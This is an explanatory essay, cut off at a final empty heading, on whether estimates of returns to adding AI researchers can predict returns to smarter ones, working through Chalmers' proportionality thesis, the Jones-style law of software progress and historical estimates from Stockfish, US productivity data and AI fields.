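# Whether returns to smarter AI researchers can be inferred from returns to more researchers

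## More researchers, faster researchers and better researchers

Better algorithms, data and training methods let developers get more out of the same computer chips, and this software progress has driven much of the improvement in artificial intelligence (AI). Economists and forecasters have estimated how much faster software improves when more people work on it. Their estimates give an AI laboratory a rough idea of what to expect from doubling its research staff. It is not obvious that these estimates also help predict the effect of replacing each researcher with a smarter one.

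Smarter researchers matter because of an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined a machine that surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument depends on the ability of the designers, while the estimates concern their number.

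### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He uses AI+ to mean a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ to mean a system as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. In his argument, the first AI+ creates a successor more intelligent by at least a fixed margin δ, each successor does the same, and after enough generations one of them is AI++.

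A chain like this requires each designer to be able to outdo the one before. Chalmers supports this with an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence, or at least a certain kind of gain, always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) states the thesis more precisely: among systems of a certain class, a designer whose intelligence is higher by δ can design systems whose intelligence is also higher by δ.

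Chalmers gives a formal version that avoids the word "intelligence". Let G measure some cognitive capacity, such as programming ability, and let G′(x) be the highest G that system x can build into another system. Chalmers calls G self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold. First, we can build something with more G than we have. Second, in all later generations, whenever system a has more G than system b, G′(a)/G′(b) is at least as large as G(a)/G(b). A designer with 10% more G than another can then build something with at least 10% more G than the other can. If every generation gains exactly 10%, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

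The thesis relates the G of what a designer can build to the designer's own G, not to the number of designers. A thousand copies of the same system might finish the next design sooner, but each would have the same G as the original.

Chalmers did not claim to have proved the thesis, and he listed ways it might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. A more intelligent system may not be a better designer. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and then a 2.5% gain, in which case intelligence would level off a little over a fifth above its starting point. He also pointed out that if the thesis holds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one, so the argument is interesting only for measures that roughly match our intuitions. Staff numbers do not have this problem, because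 everyone agrees on what twice as many people means.

He argues for the thesis only briefly. He expects modest gains in ability to bring disproportionately large breakthroughs, and he compares what Alan Turing designed with what an average person designs. In the 2012 reply he called the thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it. He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. Most people will doubt that. A teacher who is 10% better than a colleague does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. According to the thesis, AI design is different in this respect, and the parody helps to show that this claim needs its own evidence.

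An intelligence explosion requires growth that keeps accelerating while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and other defenders have given too little support for so strong an assumption. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is far more sympathetic to Good, but his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) also treats the size of the returns as an open problem, and it discusses the returns on brain size, speed and population under separate headings.

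### Speed, numbers and quality

The most familiar version of that distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three forms a superhuman intellect could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a software emulation of a human brain that runs a million times faster than the original. The emulation would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

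Collective superintelligence comes from many smaller intellects working together, and it is strongest on tasks they can split into pieces and do at the same time. For example, a laboratory could find the best of 500 training recipes by giving one to each of 500 researchers. The laboratory can improve by adding researchers or by organising them better.

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. It need not be faster than a person at the things people can do, although *Quality superintelligence*, a reference entry by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum, requires it to be at least as fast as a typical human mind. In the laboratory with the 500 recipes, such a researcher would see why all the recipes share a flaw and propose a method that was not on the list.

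The same distinctions apply to improvements much smaller than a leap to superintelligence. A speed improvement lets the same researcher do the same thinking in less time. A collective improvement adds more researchers of the same kind. A quality improvement gives a researcher better ideas, or better judgement about what to try, at the same speed.

The reading-group guide compares speeding people up with adding more people, using the task of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one, because they would mostly repeat each other's search. The guide cannot extend the comparison to quality, because it is not obvious how to multiply quality by ten, and a mind can be better in several ways.

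The categories overlap. An ordinary researcher who thinks a thousand times faster can quickly work through a thousand candidate explanations and mention only the best one, which colleagues will take for insight. Chalmers stipulated in 2010 that added speed alone does not count as added intelligence. Two years later he imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, and he placed it many levels above us. He agreed with the AI researcher Marcus Hutter that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. He suggested separating gains in speed from gains in the underlying algorithm, then stipulating which of them to call intelligence.

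Groups can look smart as well. The guide argues that a fast individual should be able to do anything a comparable group can, since the individual doesn't have to spend time communicating, except that a group often brings together people with different knowledge and approaches. A well-run laboratory that passes each problem to the right specialist will seem cleverer than anyone who works there. Bostrom adds that the three forms have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. A large workforce of middling researchers might therefore design a better researcher. How large the workforce would have to be, and how long it would take, depends on the returns to research labour, for which economists have a standard equation.

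### The standard law of progress

The equation goes back to a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. With S for software efficiency and N for research labour, it reads:

growth rate of S = θ · N^λ · S^(−β)

Software efficiency, S, is the amount of AI performance that developers get from a fixed amount of computing. The left side is the proportional growth rate of S, or the percentage by which it rises in a year. N is the research effort at that moment, in practice often a count of researchers. The constant θ sets the overall pace but does not affect whether progress speeds up or slows down.

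The duplication exponent, λ, determines how much faster progress goes when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the number raises the pace by about 41%, because some of the new researchers repeat work that others are already doing. If every researcher and every experiment ran twice as fast, however, progress would go twice as fast whatever the value of λ, because the same work would take half the time.

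Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling of software efficiency, S, cuts a given staff's rate of proportional progress by a factor of 2^β, where β is the difficulty exponent. When β is 1, a staff of constant size makes half as much proportional progress each year after S doubles.

Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to headcount. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. When λ is below 1, this is exact only if the staff grows at a steady percentage rate, in which case S eventually grows r times as fast as the staff. The laboratory head can also use r to compare two laboratories that start with the same software and don't share results. If one always has twice the staff of the other, its software will be ahead by a factor of 2^r in the long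 run.

So far the researchers have been people, and N has grown only when somebody hired more of them. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computer hardware. Efficiency in running the model decides how many of them there are: when it doubles, the same chips run twice as many copies. In symbols N = c · S, where c depends on the hardware. Putting this into the law of progress gives

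growth rate of S = θ · c^λ · S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of S now has two effects on the pace of progress. The extra copies multiply it by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing.

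Forethought gives an example with invented numbers. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of running it, so two systems can run on the same hardware. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Physical limits would stop any real process at some point. Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for the accelerating case, in which software improvements alone keep speeding up AI progress while the hardware stays the same.

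The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how soon the acceleration becomes dramatic. In the equation, S becomes infinite after a time of 1/((λ−β)·g), where g is the growth rate when the AI systems take over, so an r barely above 1 can mean a long wait. Epoch AI also cautions that the model treats thinking as the only input to research, whereas real AI research also uses computing power to test ideas. If software progress does little to reduce that need, the model overstates the likelihood of an explosion.

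### What the formula leaves out

In the toy example, all AI systems are equally productive and never get better at research, so only their number changes. In a footnote, Chalmers credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with discussing this process in 1985 and calls it a "population explosion", distinct from the intelligence explosion Good had in mind. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction when he discussed a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers running brain emulations replace skilled human workers. The model's economy doubles within months, but no agent in it is smarter than an existing human.

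Yudkowsky illustrated a threshold at 1 with a nuclear pile, which sustains a chain reaction when each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron. He did not intend this as an argument by analogy. The comparison fits adding copies of a researcher better than making researchers more intelligent, because neutrons are all alike and researchers are counted in N as if they were too.

*Superintelligence 6*, the next instalment of the reading guide, reports that Bostrom's formula divides "optimization power" by "recalcitrance". His book defines optimization power as design effort weighted by its quality, but does not give the weights. Forethought also accounts for quality when it moves beyond the toy example. It counts an improvement in what AI systems can do as a "doubling" of software if it raises their cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would have. This unit is reasonable,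 but it does not specify how many ordinary researchers a given improvement in judgement is worth. Without that number, nobody can say how many doublings a smarter model represents.

The gap matters in practice because many software improvements raise the quality of AI systems. More efficient training, as distinct from more efficient running, lets a developer train a larger and more capable model on the same hardware, and Forethought observes that developers usually prefer a more capable model to a cheaper copy of the old one. The difficulty exponent does not fill the gap either. Thorstad expects good ideas to become harder to find, but notes that this is a claim about what a fixed research input yields. The claim is compatible with AI systems supplying a much better input.

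Estimates based on human researchers have this problem too. Estimating r from past data requires a value for N, and the number of people in the field is often the best one available. Forethought concedes, about one such estimate, that the average quality of the researchers may have changed over the period. If the field attracted stronger people as it grew, some of the progress attributed to their number came from their ability, and if it attracted weaker people, the estimate understates what extra researchers of constant quality would have added.

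## Theory: when a return to headcount fixes the return to quality

To make N reflect the quality of its researchers, a laboratory can count an unusually good researcher as several ordinary ones. Economists call this measuring labor in efficiency units. A researcher who achieves as much as five ordinary colleagues supplies five units, and N becomes the number of units, not people. The rest of the law of progress stays the same.

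On this assumption, an estimate of the return to more researchers is also an estimate of the return to better ones. If each of N researchers supplies q units, the law contains (q·N)^λ, so doubling q has the same effect as doubling N. Forecasters often count AI systems this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, puts a growing number of "effective researchers" from AI into the standard law, with λ at 3/4 and β at 2.4 for technology in general.

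### First-year students and Alec Radford

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to measuring AI research labour in efficiency units. If these units are interchangeable, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also suggests that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

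The duplication exponent λ does not remove the problem. A lower λ raises the staff needed to match a better researcher, but N^λ has no upper limit, so some staff is always large enough. If Radford would speed up a project tenfold, matching that would take a hundred times the staff when λ is 0.5 and ten thousand times the staff when λ is 0.25.

A 1999 chess game gives a rough idea of what a crowd can do. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" that more than 50,000 people joined at least once. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and four young chess stars coordinated the discussion. Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky points out that the team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, so numbers made up for some, but not all, of the difference in skill. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the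 game, which weakens the evidence substantially. Many voters were also too weak to contribute much, and a majority vote may be a poor way to combine their judgments.

The efficiency-units assumption is much easier to defend for small differences in quality. A programmer who fixes eleven faults a week does the work of 1.1 programmers who fix ten. If the pace of progress rises smoothly with both quality and numbers, any slight gain in quality has the same effect as some slight gain in numbers. Tadepalli keeps a version of the assumption for this reason. Within a single research task, he treats an AI that does the work outstandingly well as equivalent to one that does it adequately at low cost, and he calls this "more palatable" than making the assumption for AI research as a whole.

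This defence shows that an exchange rate between the quality and number of researchers exists, but not what the rate is. It also gives no reason to expect the same rate for slightly better researchers as for vastly better ones, and an intelligence explosion would have to progress from the first to the second.

### Three channels

Without efficiency units, speed and quality need their own places in the law:

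growth rate of S = θ · N^λ · s · q^γ · S^(−β)

Here s is the speed at which researchers and their experiments run, and its exponent is 1 because duplication does not reduce the gain from speed. The variable q is the quality of the researchers' thinking, measured on an arbitrary scale, and its exponent γ measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to it.

Suppose again that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware and that each software improvement feeds back through only one channel.

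If developers use more efficient running to run more copies, progress accelerates if λ is above β, as in the standard model.

If gains in running efficiency go toward making each copy and its experiments faster, s grows in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(1−β), so progress accelerates if β is below 1.

Suppose developers use more efficient training to make the AI researchers better, while keeping the number of copies and their speed fixed. Let researcher quality q grow as S^ε, where S is training efficiency, so that quality doubles ε times when S doubles. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(γε−β), and progress accelerates if γε is greater than β.

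Only the product γε matters for quality. It is the number of times the pace of research doubles, through better thinking alone, when training efficiency doubles, and measuring it doesn't require an agreed unit of intelligence. If the laboratory replaced every quality score with its square, γ would halve, ε would double and the product would stay the same. Using the product therefore avoids much of the trouble that Chalmers had with scales of intelligence.

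The online comment *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* gives an informal version of the condition for research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In its scenario, an automated researcher starts at the level of a top human expert, does the research needed to double its own taste, and then doubles it again. If the second doubling takes less time than the first, and the pattern continues, taste grows explosively. In the notation used here, that happens when γε is above β.

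In the special case of efficiency units, q is measured in ordinary researchers and γ equals λ. The quality condition then becomes ελ > β, or εr > 1, so the returns to headcount determine the returns to quality if ε is also known.

That q rises without limit as S grows is too weak an assumption about ε to show that quality alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines such an explosion as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms, which implies explosive growth in the number of AIs. It adds in a footnote that their intelligence would also explode if it is an increasing, unbounded function of effective training compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by training efficiency. A logarithm meets that condition, so if q grew only as the logarithm of S, more copies could drive an explosion in which intelligence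 also rose without limit. But quality alone could never sustain one, however large γ was, because any positive power of S eventually outgrows any power of its logarithm.

### What headcount data can settle

When research labour and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, the left side of the law is constant, so the right side must be constant too. If speed and quality don't change, λ times the growth rate of labour must then equal β times the growth rate of software. Dividing the growth rate of software by that of labour gives r = λ/β. Any values of λ and β with the same ratio fit the data equally well.

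More data of the same kind may not help separate λ from β. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) examined 67 years of figures on American productivity and the number of researchers. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 observations are worth about three independent ones for this purpose. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) deals with the same difficulty in AI research by drawing r from one range and the returns to parallel labour from another, then setting β to whatever value makes them consistent. The evidence is about r, and the returns to parallel labour are largely assumed.

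Erdil and colleagues estimated that r is 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish, using tests per day as the measure of research effort. If we assume, for example, that λ is 0.6, then β is 0.6/0.83, or about 0.72. More copies do not produce acceleration, because 0.6 is below 0.72, but greater speed does, because 1 is above 0.72. Better thinking produces acceleration only if γε exceeds 0.72, and we can't tell from this calculation whether it does.

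The value of 0.6 is only an illustration. Erdil and colleagues could estimate the two exponents separately for Stockfish because its research effort and efficiency did not rise in step. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. The table compares these estimates with the assumed case and the limiting case of no duplication.

| λ | β when r = 0.83 | More copies | Greater speed | Better thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
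| 0.39 (fitted for Stockfish) | 0.48 | slows down | accelerates | accelerates if γε > 0.48 |
| 0.6 (assumed) | 0.72 | slows down | accelerates | accelerates if γε > 0.72 |
| 1 (no duplication) | 1.20 | slows down | slows down | accelerates if γε > 1.20 |

Estimates of r put an upper limit on the γε needed for acceleration, because all three channels share β. If doubling the staff can at most double the pace, λ cannot exceed 1 and β cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.20 here. A γε above 1.20 would then be enough for acceleration, whatever the amount of duplication. But headcount data contain no information about γε itself. Using r as the return to quality assumes that γε equals λ, which understates the gains from quality if γε is larger than λ and overstates them if it is smaller.

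The return to quality may not have to exceed β by itself. If training and running improve together, so that each doubling of software doubles the number of copies and makes them better, the exponents add, and progress accelerates when λ + γε is above β. In the worked example, γε then needs to exceed only 0.12, so a laboratory with r slightly below 1 could still see accelerating progress from a fairly modest return to quality. But a more capable model often needs more compute to run. If that held the growth of N to the square root of S, γε would have to exceed 0.42.

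Yudkowsky's account of human science shows why the separate exponents matter. The number of scientists has grown enormously, but he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He considers two explanations. Problems may have become harder, which corresponds to a high β, or discoveries may build on earlier discoveries, so that extra people working at the same time have little to do, which corresponds to a low λ. Either could produce the same disappointing return to headcount, but of the two, only a high β raises the hurdle for quality. Yudkowsky puts much of the blame on human bureaucracy, which AI researchers might not share.

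He calls the quantity that matters for Good's argument the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning what a mind gains by using its improved thinking to design faster, larger or better minds. History offers little direct evidence about it, since essentially unchanged human brains produced all known technology. The number of researchers and the knowledge they start from have both grown many times over, but q has hardly changed on the scale Good had in mind, so no statistical method can recover its effect.

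Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed computing power growing at the same rate even after computers had far surpassed the human brain. Kurzweil suggested off the cuff that better chips might become harder to design at the same rate as the designers became better at solving problems. That would require γε to equal β exactly, which is possible but would be a coincidence, because β describes the problem and γε describes the researchers. Yudkowsky thinks it is more natural to expect better engineers to make faster progress than the trend set by human ones.

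The speed channel gives a simple version of Yudkowsky's argument. If chips double in speed every 18 months while their designers think at a constant speed, then designers who run on those chips take 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, and they reach infinite speed after 36 months. Yudkowsky does not take these figures literally. They amount to setting β to zero. With β at 0.72, the first three doublings would take 18, about 15 and about 12 months, and the whole series would take more than eight years.

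### Thirty times the copies or thirty times the speed

Faster thinking helps a laboratory less when its experiments do not also get faster. Forethought calculates the effect of replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while experiment compute, the computing power for testing research ideas, stays fixed. In the model, cognitive labour and experiment compute each have an exponent of 0.5, and λ is 0.6.

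Thirty times as many copies do 30^0.6 times as much useful work, which multiplies the pace of software progress by the square root of that, or 2.8. Thirty times the speed has no duplication penalty, so it multiplies the pace by the square root of 30, or 5.5. Together they make progress about 15 times as fast. Getting the 5.5 from copies alone would require nearly 300 times as many copies.

The headcount equivalent of a gain in quality is the increase in ordinary researchers that would speed progress as much. If the gain multiplies the pace by m, its headcount equivalent is m^(1/λ). When λ is 0.6, a gain that doubles the pace is equivalent to a little over three times the staff. With experiment compute fixed, as in Forethought's model, the combined exponent on the number of copies is 0.3, and the same gain is equivalent to about ten times the staff.

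The conversion rate may also change as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes one way this could happen: a fast-growing population of AI researchers takes on the tasks that are easiest to split up, leaving tasks that are harder to share. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues more broadly that whether a great deal of research effort can be used at once is a separate unknown, and that standard models assume it can. If λ fell to 0.2 in a very large workforce, doubling the pace would be equivalent to having 32 times the staff.

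This causes no error if a forecaster uses the same λ to convert quality into staff and staff back into pace, but it does if the two values differ. Suppose a forecaster equates a better researcher with three ordinary ones because λ is 0.6 in a small team. If the forecaster then adds those three to a workforce where λ is 0.2, the forecast will credit the better researcher with much less than a doubling of the pace.

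### When one idea has to clear a threshold

In all of these formulas, a given proportional gain in quality has the same headcount equivalent however difficult the research is. This may not be true if progress depends on a single very good idea. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose the quality of a researcher's ideas is normally distributed, each idea is an independent draw, and the next advance requires one idea above a certain threshold. A better researcher's ideas are one standard deviation better on average, with the same spread. The headcount equivalent is then the number of ideas from ordinary researchers that give the same chance of success as one idea from the better researcher.

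| Threshold, in standard deviations above the ordinary average | Ordinary researcher's chance per idea | Better researcher's chance per idea | Headcount equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6 | about 7 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | about 43 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 3.5 million | about 290 |

The same gain in quality is worth 7 ordinary researchers on an easy problem and 290 on a very hard one. An estimate from an easy period would therefore greatly understate how useful smarter researchers would be later. Duplication makes the difference larger. If extra staff produced independent ideas only in proportion to N^0.6, matching the 43 would take about 520 times the staff.

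Under these conditions, returns to headcount can be poor while returns to quality are excellent. If the threshold rises from five standard deviations to six, a staff of unchanged ability needs about 290 times as many ideas to succeed, and a historian of the field would conclude that progress had become drastically harder. A staff whose average idea had improved by one standard deviation would have the same chance of success as before. The difficulty exponent, β, then differs between channels, because a one-standard-deviation improvement in quality can offset a rise in the threshold that would otherwise require an enormous increase in headcount. Whether progress accelerates still depends on how much the software has to improve to raise the quality of ideas by that amount.

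The example also clarifies the disagreement about Radford. If his ideas were on average three standard deviations better than a student's, and the threshold were six standard deviations above the student's average, about 1.4 million students would match him. Efficiency units require only that some number of students could match him, even if no employer could hire that many. Tadepalli's objection holds strictly only if there are some ideas that a first-year student has no chance of having.

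The answer changes if the value of ideas has a Pareto tail. Very good ideas are then much less rare, and the chance that an idea is worth more than some amount t is proportional to t^(−k) in the tail. If k is 2 and the better researcher's ideas are each worth twice as much, the headcount equivalent is 4 at every threshold in the tail. The best of four times as many ideas is also typically worth twice as much, so the headcount equivalent of better researchers can be inferred from what a laboratory gains by adding people. Efficiency units are then accurate even over large ranges.

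If the values of ideas have a Pareto tail, and a better researcher added a fixed amount to each idea's value instead of multiplying it, the advantage would fade at high thresholds, because a fixed amount makes little difference to an idea that is already worth a lot. Using the same exchange rate between headcount and quality on hard problems as on easy ones would then overstate the value of quality on the hard ones.

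### When execution sets the pace

Some projects spend most of their time building and running experiments and little time deciding which to run. Suppose the split is 90% to 10%. A researcher who reaches the same decisions in half the time shortens the project by only 5%. If the project's speed is proportional to its headcount, hiring about 5% more people would save the same amount of time. A forecaster who knew that doubling the staff had doubled the project's speed would greatly overstate the value of deciding twice as fast if they assumed it had the same effect.

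Yudkowsky gives high-energy physics and parts of astronomy as examples of fields where equipment limits the pace of research. If all astronomers thought twice as fast, he expects they would mainly be twice as frustrated about telescope time. But he doubts that most research is like this. Laboratories that close at night so their researchers can sleep are evidently limited more by researchers' time than by their instruments.

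He also allows that smarter scientists, as opposed to faster ones, might ask better questions or learn more from existing data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI researchers to reuse old data and plan experiments far more carefully. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes the extreme case, in which a researcher with enough taste could design the next system from experiments other people have already done. Suppose the better researcher in the project above decides in half the time and also needs only half as many experiments. The project then takes half as long, and the same researcher is worth a doubling of the staff instead of an extra 5%.

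## What historical estimates of research labour measure

Published values of r, the returns to headcount, come from records of how fast a technology improved and how much research went into it. The people who compiled these records were not studying researchers' ability, so what we can infer about it depends on what they counted as research.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method, described earlier, divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, gives the best-known result, an r of about 0.32 for the United States economy. This means that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about a quarter. Erdil and colleagues reexamined the same data, in which productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15% between 1948 and 2014. Dividing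 the first figure by the second gives 0.27.

Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research staff gives a reliable estimate of r only if both have been growing steadily for a long time. A laboratory whose staff never grew would still improve its software, and dividing by zero staff growth would give an infinite r.

Where there are enough data, economists can instead fit the whole law of progress to a time series. The law has three unknowns, θ, λ and β, so fitting it requires growth figures for at least three periods, and more if the model allows for random fluctuations. Such a series exists for the chess program Stockfish. Its developers estimate how much each new version gains in Elo, the standard scale of playing strength. A gain of 100 points is worth about as much as doubling the program's computing time, so Elo gains can be converted into gains in the efficiency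 of running the program. The research input is the number of tests of proposed changes that the project completes each day.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its number of tests by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, well above the threshold of 1. Fitting the full series gives the 0.83 used earlier, with a standard error of 0.15. The fit is the better guide, although its estimate is only a little more than one standard error below 1.

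The fit also provides some evidence that testing affected progress at all. If testing had no effect, a result this strong would occur about 4 times in 1,000. But causation may partly run the other way, because people may run more tests when the program seems easy to improve. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

The US figures fail the same check. Research input grew roughly thirtyfold over the period, but Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that it had no influence on productivity (p = 0.13). Research input and productivity both rose so smoothly that an unrelated upward trend would fit the productivity data almost as well. Accepting the estimate of 0.32 therefore requires other reasons to believe that researchers drive productivity.

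### Fields with a single growth rate

For most software, the only output figure is an average rate of improvement over several years. Erdil and colleagues estimated r for four such fields, using the number of different authors who published in each as the research input. In the table, the growth in authors is derived from the efficiency doubling time and the ratio of growth rates.

| Field | Type of efficiency | Efficiency doubled every | Growth in authors per year | Ratio of growth rates | Median r (90% interval) |
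|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | training | 9 months | 89% | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | training, in amount of practice needed | 11 months | 58% | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | running | 2 years | 9% | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | running | 6.3 years | 8% | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) |

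Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. SAT solvers search for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints. SAT solvers have by far the highest r, although their efficiency doubled much more slowly than that of vision systems. Their r is high because so few new authors entered the field.

The medians come from Bayesian estimates, which start from a prior distribution over the unknowns and update it on the data. The prior for r was very wide, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from about 0.03 to 37.5. One observation per field was enough to narrow it to the intervals in the table because Erdil and colleagues chose a prior under which inputs and outputs typically both grow exponentially at steady rates, and r then equals the ratio of those rates. Every median in the table lies between that ratio and the prior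 median of 1. One observation is also too few to test whether the model fits. Epoch AI therefore gives more weight to the estimate for Stockfish.

The separate exponents are even less reliable. The median estimate of λ, the duplication exponent, is above 1 in all four fields. For computer vision it is 1.41, but the 90% interval runs from 0.29 to 6.02, which is too wide to support any conclusion. An exponent of 1.41 would mean that doubling the number of vision researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.7. An estimate that high could arise if researchers' quality rose as the field grew.

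Ho and Whitfill extended this work to language models in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), using the number of papers as the input. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, their central estimates of r for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its 90% interval lies entirely above 1. In the same article's calculation, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels after full automation and no other obstacle slowed it.

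Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They measured growth in log points, where a quantity that grows by 1.0 a year is multiplied by about 2.7. OpenAI's staff grew by about 0.85 a year and its spending on computing by 1.3, while the training efficiency of language models rose by about 1.1. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight because it took up about two-thirds of the research budget, so combined input grew by 1.15 a year. Dividing efficiency growth by this gives an r of about 0.96. Dividing by staff growth alone would have given 1.3, so some of the apparent return to researchers may come from experiment compute.

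The rate of software progress is uncertain too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates for language models from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year for all training methods together. For the first stage at the largest scale, the estimate is 2.5-fold. The paper also cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of software by that of staff gives anything from 0.4 to 3.3, depending on the figures chosen.

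Comparing these values to 1 is also problematic because that threshold is for efficiency in running the model, while the figures for vision and language models measure efficiency in training. Ho and Whitfill note that the threshold applies to training efficiency only if researchers get smarter in a way that raises their effective number in proportion to training compute. In the earlier notation, this sets ε to 1, with quality measured in ordinary researchers. The growth rates in the table provide no evidence for this assumption about quality.

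### How each measure counts a better researcher

A count of authors gives everyone the same weight. A student who contributed to one paper adds one to the count, and so does the inventor of a method that the whole field uses. If the inventor speeds up the field, efficiency rises with no change in the measured labour input.

Ho and Whitfill prefer to measure research input by counting papers, partly because productive researchers publish more of them. A paper count does give them more weight, but a trivial paper adds as much to it as an important one. The count can also rise without any increase in research effort. If researchers began to split the same work into twice as many papers, measured input would double and the estimate of r would be too low.

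Staff counts treat all employees alike, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that the number of employees may not track the number of researchers. A company that hires more salespeople will seem to have expanded its research.

The number of tests is an even less direct measure of research labour. If a Stockfish developer learns to recognise bad ideas before testing them, the program improves as quickly as before with fewer tests. An analyst would conclude that testing had become more productive, when in fact the developer's judgement had improved. The 0.83 for Stockfish is a return to tests, and better judgement could have contributed to it without increasing the measured input.

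Spending comes closest to accounting for researchers' quality, because employers usually pay more for better people. Suppose a hypothetical laboratory has 100 junior researchers at $200,000 each and 10 senior researchers at $2 million each. If it hires another 10 senior researchers at the same salary, its headcount rises by 9% and its salary bill by 50%. In a competitive market, a laboratory would pay ten times as much only for someone who contributed about ten times as much, so the rise in the salary bill would be the better measure of the added labour.

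How well this works depends on the wage used to convert spending into labour. Dividing the laboratory's salary bill by its own average salary gives the headcount again. Dividing by the salary of a fixed type of worker keeps the effect of hiring better people, but it also counts salary increases caused by competition as extra research. If rivals drove all the laboratory's salaries up threefold, its measured input would triple although nobody did any more work.

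Bloom and his co-authors measured research input by dividing American spending on research and other intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This measure gives some extra weight to well-paid researchers. But its unit may have changed over time, since a college graduate in 1949 is very different from one in 2015, as Erdil and colleagues point out. If the expansion of higher education made the average graduate less able, a unit of input represents less ability in later years than in earlier ones, and the estimates would overstate input growth and understate r.

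Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar measure for AI companies, namely total research spending adjusted for changes in the prices of researchers and computing. They say that no existing price index suits AI research, because the price of computing falls quickly and wages do not. They would also like companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately, so that economists could treat each group as its own input. Seniority is a rough guide to ability, but these numbers would at least show whether a company's growth came from experienced people or beginners.

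### The bias when average quality changes

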